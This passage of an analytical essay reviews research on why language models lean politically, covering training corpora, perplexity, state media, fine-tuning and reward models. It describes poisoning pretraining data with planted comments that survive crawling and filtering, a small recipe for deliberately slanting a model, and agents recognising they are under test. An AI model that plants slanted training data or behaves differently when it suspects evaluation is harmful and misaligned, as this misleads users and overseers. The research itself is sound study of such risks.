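Another possibility is that the agents guessed what the researchers were looking for. The purpose isn't hard to work out when a manager rejects good work six times without giving a reason and a questionnaire about unions and inequality follows. The researchers found clear signs in the agents' writing that some had recognised that they were in a study. *Things Are Getting Stranger* (2026), from Hall's lab, Free Systems, reports that agents in the lab's other projects sometimes detect a test. It also cites Anthropic's finding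 that its model Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of evaluation transcripts. But an agent can recognise a test without guessing its aim. Agents that had guessed the aim of this one should also have reacted to being paid by coin flip, and the agents mostly didn't.

The most worrying possibility is that bad working conditions change how agents behave on other tasks, such as judging insurance claims or shortlisting job applicants. The experiment did no training, so it can't have changed the models themselves, but the shift might spread to other tasks within one session or along a chain of notes. Hall told Lichtenberg that "There's no gap between what these agents say and what they do", but this was a prediction, and in June 2026 Hall still described the link to behaviour as something to be studied. Sakhawat's finding that models' questionnaire answers did not predict their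 mistakes in detecting political bias gives some reason to doubt the link.

The Wire, an Indian news site, objects that such systems only simulate patterns of language and don't become Marxist in any meaningful sense. The researchers would mostly agree, but they reply that a role can matter if the agent playing it makes decisions about people.

Changing what happens after the rejections would help to separate the three readings. The table gives the result each one predicts.

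| After the rejections | Playing a frustrated worker | Guessing the study's aim | Change of disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers say they expect *more* faith in the system | Shift remains | Shift shrinks or reverses | Shift remains |
| The manager apologises and blames a software fault | Shift shrinks | Shift remains | Shift remains |
| The agent does 20 unrelated tasks, then summarises news of a strike, with no survey | Shift fades | No shift | Shift remains |

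The last row is the most important because it measures the agents' work instead of their opinions. Whoever scores the summaries shouldn't know which agents had their work rejected. The first row needs careful interpretation because models tend to go along with what they are told. Telling them what is expected could change their answers even if no agent in the original experiment had guessed it. Free Systems has described a similar design for a different question, in which one group of models learns that people will review its reasoning, another works under normal research conditions and a third gets no signal.

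Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The researchers ran Sonnet three times, which makes a chance result less likely but would not reveal a flaw in the design. All three companies have since released newer models. On 3 December, Hall (2026) announced results from newly funded projects in *Our Free Systems Fall Grants program*, including tests of "AI agents at work", under the headline "Claude goes on strike". A strike would be an action rather than a survey answer, but this headline deserves the same caution as the earlier ones.

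A replication could also test the reverse situation, in which the agent runs a small business and a government licensing office rejects its adequate application six times without giving a reason. If agents take on the voice that fits their situation, their answers should move against regulation and towards free markets. If they move towards redistribution and unions again, something other than the story must be causing the leftward shift.

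## Tracing slant to the pretraining data

Hall traced the disgruntled agents' views to Reddit, and people often explain chatbots' default slant similarly, by saying that the web leans left and so models trained on it do too. Checking this requires examining the training data, which most companies keep secret, so researchers have studied models from the few developers that publish theirs.

Ceron and colleagues chose three models whose training texts don't overlap: OLMo 3 (from the Allen Institute for AI), Falcon2, and Pythia. They counted the left-leaning and right-leaning documents in each corpus, worked out which policies the documents supported, and compared the results with the models' answers.

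### Counting left and right

OLMo 3's main corpus, Dolma3, is 4.05 terabytes, too much to classify, so the researchers drew a random sample. They excluded the code and mathematics sections and discarded non-English text, leaving 473,837 documents. They drew smaller samples from the corpora of Falcon2 and Pythia, and from Dolmino3, a more heavily filtered dataset that OLMo 3 is trained on late in pretraining. They also examined two of OLMo 3's fine-tuning datasets, one of example answers and one of answers ranked by preference.

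Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider the vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), the policies the text favoured, and what it left out. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the document counted as political. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma's label was used. Neutral documents ranged from recipes to balanced articles about elections.

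The left-to-right ratio is the number of left-leaning documents divided by the number of right-leaning ones.

| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 18,196 | 10,260 | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 5,758 | 3,472 | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon2 | 194,335 | 6,089 | 2,676 | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
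| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 174,849 | 7,807 | 3,060 | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
| Example answers | Fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 144,927 | 3,289 | 523 | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| Preference data | Fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 223,736 | 4,205 | 941 | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

In Dolma3, 3.84% of the documents leaned left, 2.17% leaned right, and the other 94% were neutral, so 64% of the political documents leaned left. A model that reproduced this mix would lean left in about two-thirds of its political passages, a milder slant than many audits of finished chatbots have found.

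Political text makes up a smaller share of the fine-tuning datasets than of the pretraining ones, about 2.5% of documents compared with 5.4%, but it is much more lopsided. Some of it may not be political in the usual sense. One common topic in the fine-tuning datasets has the keywords "stereotypes", "harmful" and "inclusive", which suggests that it covers assistants' responses to offensive requests. The classifier's instructions listed support for social justice as a sign of a left lean, so the classifier could have counted a polite refusal to tell a racist joke as left-leaning.

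### How wrong the ratio could be

The intervals in the table account for sampling error but not for classifier errors. Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on news articles labelled by people. Its *recall*, the share of articles in a category that it correctly identified, was 75% for right-leaning articles but only 59% for left-leaning ones, and it called most of those it missed neutral. If recall were the same on Dolma3, the true counts would be about 18,196 / 0.59 = 30,800 left-leaning documents and 10,260 / 0.75 = 13,700 right-leaning ones, and the ratio would rise from 1.77 to 2.25. On a small set of documents from the training data, recall was 81% for the left and 89% for the right, which would give a ratio of 1.95.

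This correction makes the lean look larger, but correcting for neutral documents mislabelled as political could make it smaller. Neutral documents outnumber political ones by more than 15 to 1, so even a low error rate on them could matter. The left's surplus in Dolma3 is 7,936 documents. If the classifier had wrongly labelled 2% of the neutral documents left-leaning, and none right-leaning, those errors would account for the whole surplus. In the test on news articles, the classifier gave 14% of the neutral ones a political label. Ordinary web pages must be easier to classify, since it labelled only 6% of all Dolma3 documents political. But the test set drawn from the training data contained no neutral documents, so nobody has measured the error rate on such pages.

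The researchers also checked the data's political lean by looking at its sources. Among Dolma3 documents from 94 popular American news outlets, 84.6% came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were classed as left-leaning. It shows that the large news sites in the corpus are mostly left-leaning, but it doesn't cover blogs and forums.

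None of these figures shows how much *far-left* text a corpus contains, because the classifier had only one label for the whole left.

### From documents to answers

Next, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. They scored the corpus on each policy as

corpus stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. The published counts for RefinedWeb, Falcon2's corpus, give the following scores.

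| Policy | Left-leaning position | Support | Oppose | Corpus stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Support | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (minority rights, gender equality) | Support | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | Support | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy (trade, alliances) | Support | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
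| Law and order | Oppose | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | Oppose | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets, privatisation) | Oppose | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

RefinedWeb leans left on all eight policies, though barely on migration. The other five datasets also lean left on every policy, to varying degrees.

Ceron and colleagues determined the models' positions using the 239 European policy statements and the stance score, which measures how consistently a model takes a side. They then calculated the correlation between each model's eight scores and the eight scores of its training data. The correlation ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for OLMo 3, depending on the stage of training, and was 0.88 for Falcon2. It averaged 0.88 across all seven pairs of model and dataset.

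Pythia was the exception, with a correlation of 0.66 that was not statistically significant. The text in its corpus leans against restrictive migration policy, but the model's answers slightly favored it. Pythia has had no fine-tuning and often gave no valid answer, so its scores are noisy and may reflect the questionnaire more than what the model learned.

Eight policies make only eight data points, so even a high correlation is imprecise. The usual way to calculate its margin of error is to convert the correlation r to a new scale:

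z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the Fisher z scale, the margin of error is 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of policies. For r = 0.88, z is 1.38. With eight policies the margin is 0.88, so z could lie anywhere from 0.50 to 2.25. That converts back to a correlation between 0.46 and 0.98, anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect. With the same correlation from 50 policies, the range would be 0.80 to 0.93. Pythia's range is −0.09 to 0.93, so its result doesn't differ clearly from the others. Averaging the seven correlations doesn't reduce the uncertainty much, because they all rely on the same eight policies.

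A bigger problem with the correlation is that most of it could reflect only that the corpus and the model both lean left. Supporting four of the policies is left-leaning, and so is opposing the other four, so any left-leaning model will tend to have positive and negative scores on the same policies as a left-leaning corpus. A hypothetical model that leaned left equally strongly on all eight policies would show no trace of the corpus's stronger and weaker positions, yet its correlation with the RefinedWeb scores in the table would be 0.91, higher than Falcon2's 0.88. The best hint of a closer match is law and order, where both the documents and most of the models had weak positions.

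The correlation also can't show that a model learned its positions from its own corpus. The four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model that matches one will match the rest. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the views in several open corpora. GPT-4o's answers, for example, matched some of those corpora better than they matched the views of Democrats or Republicans, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it trained the model on.

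The Supreme Court study is a useful check on the eight-policy result because it has four times as many data points and doesn't sort them by party. For two versions of an earlier OLMo, the model's slant correlated with that of its actual pretraining corpus at 0.57 and 0.63, which is clear but weaker than the correlation across the eight policies. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with the fine-tuning data.

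Even a perfect correlation between a model's slant and that of its pretraining data would not show that the data caused the slant. If the people who rated the model's answers had similar politics to the people who write online, the finished model would match the corpus even if pretraining had contributed nothing. The base version of OLMo 3 is better evidence, because it leaned in the same directions before any rater was involved. However, its lean was weak, and base models are poor at answering questionnaires.

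### How much each party surprises a model

Researchers can study a base model without asking it anything, by measuring how well it predicts a text. The standard measure is *perplexity*. For a text of L tokens to which the model gives the probability P,

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a sentence. The probabilities multiply to 1/256, or 2^−8, so the perplexity is 2^(8/4) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Higher perplexity means the text was harder for the model to predict.

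Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, applied perplexity and related measures to five base models and the fine-tuned version of each. The texts were party manifestos, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches, in 37 languages altogether. Longer texts are easier to predict, so for the manifestos and national debates they gave each party a similar mix of text lengths.

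They then ranked five families of parties by how predictable their manifestos were in each of ten languages. A family scored 4 if it was always the most predictable and 0 if it was always the least, and each would score 2 if all five were equally predictable. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, social democrats scored 3.3, conservatives 2.4, socialists and other left parties 2.1, liberals 1.8 and nationalists 0.4.

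The parties to the left of the social democrats didn't score higher than conservatives, as they should have if the models simply found left-wing text more familiar. On the European Parliament speeches, the same model's perplexity didn't rise or fall steadily from left to right either. It was 19.7 for the radical left, 21.0 for the Greens, 17.7 for the main centre-left group, 17.8 for the main centre-right group and 17.9 for a right-wing Eurosceptic group. Mainstream parties may be easier to predict because the web contains more of their text, or because they use more stock phrases.

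Fine-tuning hardly changed the rankings. On the European Parliament speeches, the perplexities of the base models and their fine-tuned versions had a correlation of 0.97 or higher. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the models' unequal treatment of parties comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning barely affects it. They also found that the models translated the less predictable groups' speeches less well. Their conclusion holds for prediction, but it doesn't follow that fine-tuning barely affects the opinions a model expresses. A model can predict a communist manifesto very well and still argue against it, and fine-tuning could reverse its answer to a question about company ownership without changing how well it predicts either side's speeches.

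### Changing the training text

To show that pretraining data causes political slant, researchers have to change the data and see whether the model's slant changes. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued each model's pretraining on one of six collections of left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. Then they gave the models the Political Compass test.

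Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right. The largest shift highlighted in the paper came from left-wing Reddit forums, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 to 10. Most other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. However, the models were trained on this text last, after their normal pretraining. The same documents might have had less effect if they had been scattered through a huge corpus.

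The most thorough evidence is about governments rather than parties. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese state media from a corpus to models' answers. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that also appeared in news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. For documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had therefore spread through copying, and a developer who blocked official sites would still have collected it.

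They then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, separately on three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of the remaining web text. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy and praised its socialist system.

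This is good causal evidence because the ordinary state-controlled news used for comparison covered the same topics and dates. It's harder to say how much of the effect carries over to commercial models, whose training data is secret. Waight and colleagues looked for signs of it by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, models answering in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This correlation could partly reflect what people in those countries write without government involvement.

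State media may matter most in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles and found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

Most audits measure a different sort of slant. A model that praises China's "people's democracy" in Chinese has learned to favour a particular government, though its answer might look communist in a screenshot. The same mechanism would produce praise for a right-wing government that controlled its press. The study shows that a fairly small amount of repetitive text can shift a model's political answers, but it doesn't show that this is why chatbots favour a wealth tax in English.

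### Planting text on purpose

Governments and campaigners could try to exploit this by posting propaganda where crawlers will find it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would get through if someone posted it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters that developers use to clean a corpus. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

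0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

or about 0.13%. An automated campaign that tried a million pages would get about 1,300 documents into the corpus.

The researchers also trained small models from scratch, with and without planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This is a cleaner experiment than continuing to train a finished model, because the planted text is mixed into the corpus from the start. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5% when planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, and to 63.7% even when it made up 0.001%.

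Most of this effect disappeared after fine-tuning on ordinary example answers. In the model trained on the most planted text, the preference was then only 2.6 points higher than in an otherwise identical model trained without that text. The larger models lost more of the effect than the smaller ones, which suggests that a full-sized chatbot might lose nearly all of it, though even the largest model tested was far smaller than commercial models.

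Graf and colleagues tested brands rather than politics, and their fine-tuning data didn't favour either company, so their result doesn't show that fine-tuning also removes political slant from pretraining. OLMo 3's fine-tuning data leans left more heavily than its pretraining data, so it would be more likely to reinforce a left lean than to remove it.

### Why the corpus leans at all

The simplest explanation for a left-leaning corpus is that more of the people and organisations who publish online lean left. The list of popular American news outlets fits this, since nearly four in five counted as left-leaning. Feng and colleagues also point out that modern web text tends to be more liberal than older books. They suggest this as one reason why BERT and related models, which learned partly from a collection of books, were more socially conservative than the GPT models. A left-leaning corpus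 doesn't require a left-leaning public, though, because a newspaper with 500 articles a week adds far more text to a corpus than 500 readers who never post anything.

Developers also filter the text they collect, often with a classifier that scores each page for quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that one widely used filter favoured writing from a narrow and powerful part of society. If educated professionals write most of what such a filter keeps, and they lean left, the filter would tilt the corpus left even without a political rule. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers work mainly by discarding bad text and can respond to features unrelated to quality, so their side effects are hard to predict.

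The ratios are little evidence that filtering causes the lean. Dolmino3 was filtered more strictly than Dolma3, yet its ratio is slightly lower, at 1.66 compared with 1.77. Ceron and colleagues describe RefinedWeb and The Pile as the least curated of the four pretraining datasets, and those two have the highest ratios. But the datasets also draw on different sources, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. A better test would apply the classifier to the same pages before and after filtering.

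Websites can also stay out of a corpus by asking AI crawlers not to collect their pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the instructions that 3,668 news outlets give to crawlers. They found that 58% of politically neutral outlets disallowed OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar gap between reputable news sites, 60% of which disallowed at least one AI crawler, and misinformation sites, 9.1% of which did. Some publishers that block most crawlers have licensing deals with OpenAI, so their articles may still reach its models.

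Since left-leaning outlets block crawlers more often than right-leaning ones, blocking can't explain why a corpus leans left, and should gradually push newer corpora to the right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a popular dataset of filtered web pages. The share of hyperpartisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and that of hyperpartisan left-wing content from 18.9% to 22.4%. The right was slightly ahead in both years by this measure, whereas the left was far ahead in Dolma3 by Ceron and colleagues' list of 94 popular outlets. Both results can be right if the left dominates among large mainstream outlets and the right has a small edge among strongly partisan sites.

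In the main corpus for OLMo 2, Ceron and colleagues counted 12,790 left-leaning documents and 4,644 right-leaning ones, a ratio of 2.75. The ratio fell to 1.77 for OLMo 3. Blocking would be expected to lower the ratio, but the developers also changed their sources and filters between the two versions, so blocking may have had little to do with the drop.

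## Tracing slant to fine-tuning and human preferences

A company can end up with a left-leaning chatbot without intending to. The example answers, raters' choices and written rules against harm used in fine-tuning could each add a lean. There is now fairly good evidence that fine-tuning moves models left, but much less evidence about which step is responsible.

### From one comparison to a changed answer

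Suppose a rater compares two replies to a question about who should own the railways. Both give the arguments on each side. Reply A ends with how public ownership could help passengers and staff, and reply B ends with how competition could lower fares. The rater has no strong view on railways but picks A because it seems a little warmer.

If the reward model scored the two replies equally before, training on this pair slightly raises A's score and lowers B's. But if raters choose the warmer ending in 60% of such pairs, the usual formula linking scores to choices puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

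The assistant then learns to write answers that score well. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

new probability = (1/Z) × old probability × e^(β × r)

Here r is the reward model's score, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how far training may move the assistant from its starting point. In the railway example, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5^β. The results below assume that the assistant wrote the two endings equally often before training.

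| β | Share of answers with ending A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the assistant to answer the same way almost every time. The preference can also spread to other topics, because the reward model learns whatever features predict the raters' choices. If replies like A mention staff more often than prices, an answer about banks or hospitals may also score higher for mentioning staff. The assistant would then sound more favorable to public ownership, though no rater had meant to support it.

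### Raters, rules and borrowed answers

Fine-tuning a model on examples that aren't political can still shift its political answers, and developers can't always predict how. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one version of a model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers differed substantially from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and had no clear lean.

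Raters' politics matter more directly. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), raters of different parties labelled users' reactions to LGBTQ+ news differently. The researchers then fine-tuned separate models on the labels of Republicans, Democrats and independents. The models disagreed less than the raters had, but some of the partisan difference remained.

Careless rating can also bias the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistencies tend to push results in a particular direction rather than cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that shared working conditions could shift many raters' choices together, so a hundred raters would provide far fewer than a hundred independent judgments. Neither paper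 shows that such errors favour the left.

Written rules against harm could tilt a model left even if raters had no politics. If the rules tell raters to mark down replies that demean a group, replies arguing for mass deportation will probably break them more often than replies arguing for an amnesty, and the reward model could learn to penalise the position along with the insults. Such a rule hardly applies to economic questions like railway ownership, so if harm rules were the main cause of slant, models should lean further left on immigration and gender than on economics.

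*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced one model's preference for harmless options to the preference training stage. The model, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, showed no change during earlier training on example answers, then a sharp increase during preference training. A related reasoning model went through the same stages without acquiring the preference. Its preference data paired strong reasoning with weak reasoning, while the Instruct model's data paired chat replies, so the content of the pairs seems to matter more than the training method. The study didn't measure politics, but the developers have published the intermediate versions of the models, so anyone could test them with political questions.

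Developers also train models on answers written by other models. *Imprinting* (2026) tested whether this can pass a "teacher" model's character to a "student". Some teachers tended to accept harmful requests and others to avoid them, but the students were trained only on the teachers' correct answers to science and mathematics questions, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. The study concludes that such training can shift a student's behaviour. A political lean might spread between companies in a similar way. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* suggests that other developers may have trained on ChatGPT's answers and picked up its lean, but calls it unlikely that this could explain the lean of all 24 chat models it tested.

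### Before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can measure what fine-tuning adds by giving a base model and its fine-tuned version the same questions. Santurkar and others did this in 2023 with American opinion surveys. Their dataset contains 493 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups, according to *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), which reuses it. For each question, they compared the distribution of a model's answers with that of each group's answers. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports that Santurkar and others found that base models tended to start further right and moved left after fine-tuning. The same paper cites a 2022 study by Perez and others, on how preference training changes the opinions models express, as evidence that models still take right-leaning positions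 on some topics.

Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* gave political orientation tests to 24 chat models, most of which leaned left. The five base models it tested, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, scored close to the centre, which seems to rule out pretraining as the cause of the slant.

However, randomly chosen answers scored almost the same as the base models' answers. On average, 42% of the base models' replies contained no valid answer, compared with 11% for the chat models. Even the base models' seemingly valid replies were hard to interpret. In samples of replies, the automatic classifier agreed with a human rater 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% of the time for base models.

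Random answers pull a score towards the centre and can hide a lean. For example, a base model that would score −4 on an economic axis if it understood every question would score about −1 if it understood only a quarter of them and guessed the rest. The study therefore calls its base-model results inconclusive. It also raises the possibility that a lean from pretraining appears only after fine-tuning, even politically neutral fine-tuning, has taught the model to answer questions.

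Some base models fail more obviously. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* dropped Mistral Nemo from its comparison because the base version always chose the option listed first, whether that was "support" or "oppose".

That study kept three other pairs of models, whose base versions gave mostly the same answers when the order of the options was reversed. It put questions from a large American survey to each version ten times, half of them with the options reversed, and placed the answers on the same scale as those of human respondents. In all three pairs, the fine-tuned version's answers were further left than the base version's.

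| Model | Leftward shift, 2022 survey | Leftward shift, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

These shifts are large. The fine-tuned models ended up around −2.75 on the 2022 survey, where strong Democrats averaged −3.06. The base models' answers were also too stable to be pure guessing, so this is better evidence than the earlier comparison.

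The researchers conclude that the partisan pattern comes mainly from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. That conclusion is too strong for Llama, whose base version already scored −1.73 in 2022, over 60% of the way from zero to its final score. The base models gave a fairly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the fine-tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. Fine-tuning may have made the models more consistent in expressing political associations they had already learned, rather than teaching them new positions.

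*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) likewise found that the base versions of three families of open models scored around zero and that fine-tuning moved them left. But when Rozado had base models write policy recommendations in 2025, most of the recommendations leaned left, though generally less than those of chat models. The base version of OLMo 3 also leaned slightly left. Most of these results are consistent with a small left lean from pretraining that fine-tuning enlarges.

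Fine-tuning also makes models give neutral answers more often, which forced-choice tests can't detect. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) accepted neutral answers, and their share rose from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma, from zero to 11.4% in Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen. A fine-tuned model can therefore take sides less often than its base version and still lean further left when it does.

### Reward models trained on facts

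A reward model is an obvious possible cause of the leftward shift, since its scores are used to train the assistant. It is also easy to test, because it scores any statement it is given. Fulay and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of statements, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic in a similar style and length. Three public reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

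To try to remove the influence of people's tastes, the researchers next trained reward models without human preference data. These models learned to score true statements above false ones from four datasets: scientific facts, claims based on Wikipedia, questions meant to elicit false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. The researchers paired each dataset with three sizes of the base model Pythia and trained each of the 12 combinations five times on different parts of the data.

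Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further. The 12 results aren't independent, because all the models came from one family and scored the same statements. Even so, they suggest that a developer could add a left lean just by training a model to be truthful.

Hidden cues in the training data might explain the lean. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also checked for cues in style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalise that word. If such cues caused the lean, a very simple model that uses only short runs of words should show it too. It did on the facts written by language models, but not on the other three datasets. Subtler cues remain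 possible, such as a textbook tone that GPT-3.5 used more often in its left-leaning statements than in its right-leaning ones.

Another explanation is that factual claims correlate with party positions. If left-leaning statements agree with established science more often, a model that rewards truth will reward them too. The breakdown by topic partly tests this. The table shows how far left-leaning statements outscored right-leaning ones on each topic, calculated by adding the topic's effect to the overall effect in the researchers' regression. A negative number means right-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only numbers within a column are comparable.

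| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Animal rights | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions, a topic about which science questions contain very little information. If scientific facts were behind the lean, climate change should rank near the top, but it doesn't. Facts may explain part of the lean, but they don't explain this pattern well.

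The base model may also have linked truth with left-wing politics before any of this training. If the carefully edited articles in its pretraining data tended to be both accurate and left-leaning, then training it to favour accuracy could also make it favour the left. That would fit the stronger lean of the larger models, which can learn more such associations. Fulay and colleagues leave the source open. Training the same models to prefer *false* statements could test this explanation. They should then lean right if they had linked truth with the left, but if they still leaned left, truth would have little to do with their slant.

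### What reward models inherit

Developers build a reward model by retraining an existing language model to produce scores, so the reward model may keep some of the original model's values. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When the two scored one-word answers to the question of what is "the greatest thing ever", the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom".

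Christian and colleagues found a similar difference across ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The researchers then trained their own reward models, built on both families, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the others after the same amount of training data.

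Achievement and relationships do not correspond to right and left, but if political leanings persist in the same way, a politically balanced group of raters might not produce a balanced reward model. This would also complicate comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, because a lean that first appears during preference training could still come from pretraining, through the reward model.

Reward models do not favour the left in every test. Elle had seven of them score the possible answers to the survey questions, and converted the scores into a distribution of opinions. The models' opinions best matched those of people from the American South with less formal education. Two of the seven, UltraRM and one from OpenAssistant, had leaned left in the tests by Fulay and colleagues.

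The measure of similarity may explain the conflict. For a question with N ordered answers, it is

similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where the distance is how far answers must move, on average, to turn one spread into the other. Suppose a reward model is indifferent between two answers, so its spread is 50:50. Its similarity is 0.95 to a group that splits 55:45, but only 0.60 to a group that splits 90:10. A reward model with weak preferences will therefore seem closest to whichever groups are most divided, even if it consistently gives slightly higher scores to left-leaning answers. It would also match strongly ideological groups poorly, as Elle found.

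Averages can hide opposite leanings in reward models, just as they can in stance scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that leading reward models preferred answers that went against racial and religious stereotypes but matched stereotypes about gender and professions. The two tendencies nearly cancelled out in the overall scores. Even a clear lean doesn't reveal its source, because a reward model trained directly on judgments can copy their flaws without showing what drives them (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026).

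### A few thousand examples

A model can be deliberately given a political lean with little data. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) did this in *PoliTune* with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They collected posts from Truth Social, a conservative social network, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger model used these posts to write instructions, each with two opposing replies, one to encourage in training and one to discourage. In one right-leaning pair, the encouraged reply describes the "devastating consequences" of Joe Biden's policies, and the discouraged reply describes their benefits.

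The left-leaning dataset had about 2,300 such pairs and the right-leaning one about 2,800. The researchers trained each model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, and changed only a small part of its parameters. The training needed only one graphics card. The models moved in the intended directions, both on the Political Compass and in ratings by GPT-4.

The ratings are a fairly easy test because the five prompts, one of them a duplicate, asked openly about the model's ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. They show that the models learned to express a side when asked about politics, but not whether a lean would appear in more ordinary tasks. One model trained on the left-leaning posts still described itself as a libertarian who believed in the rule of law.

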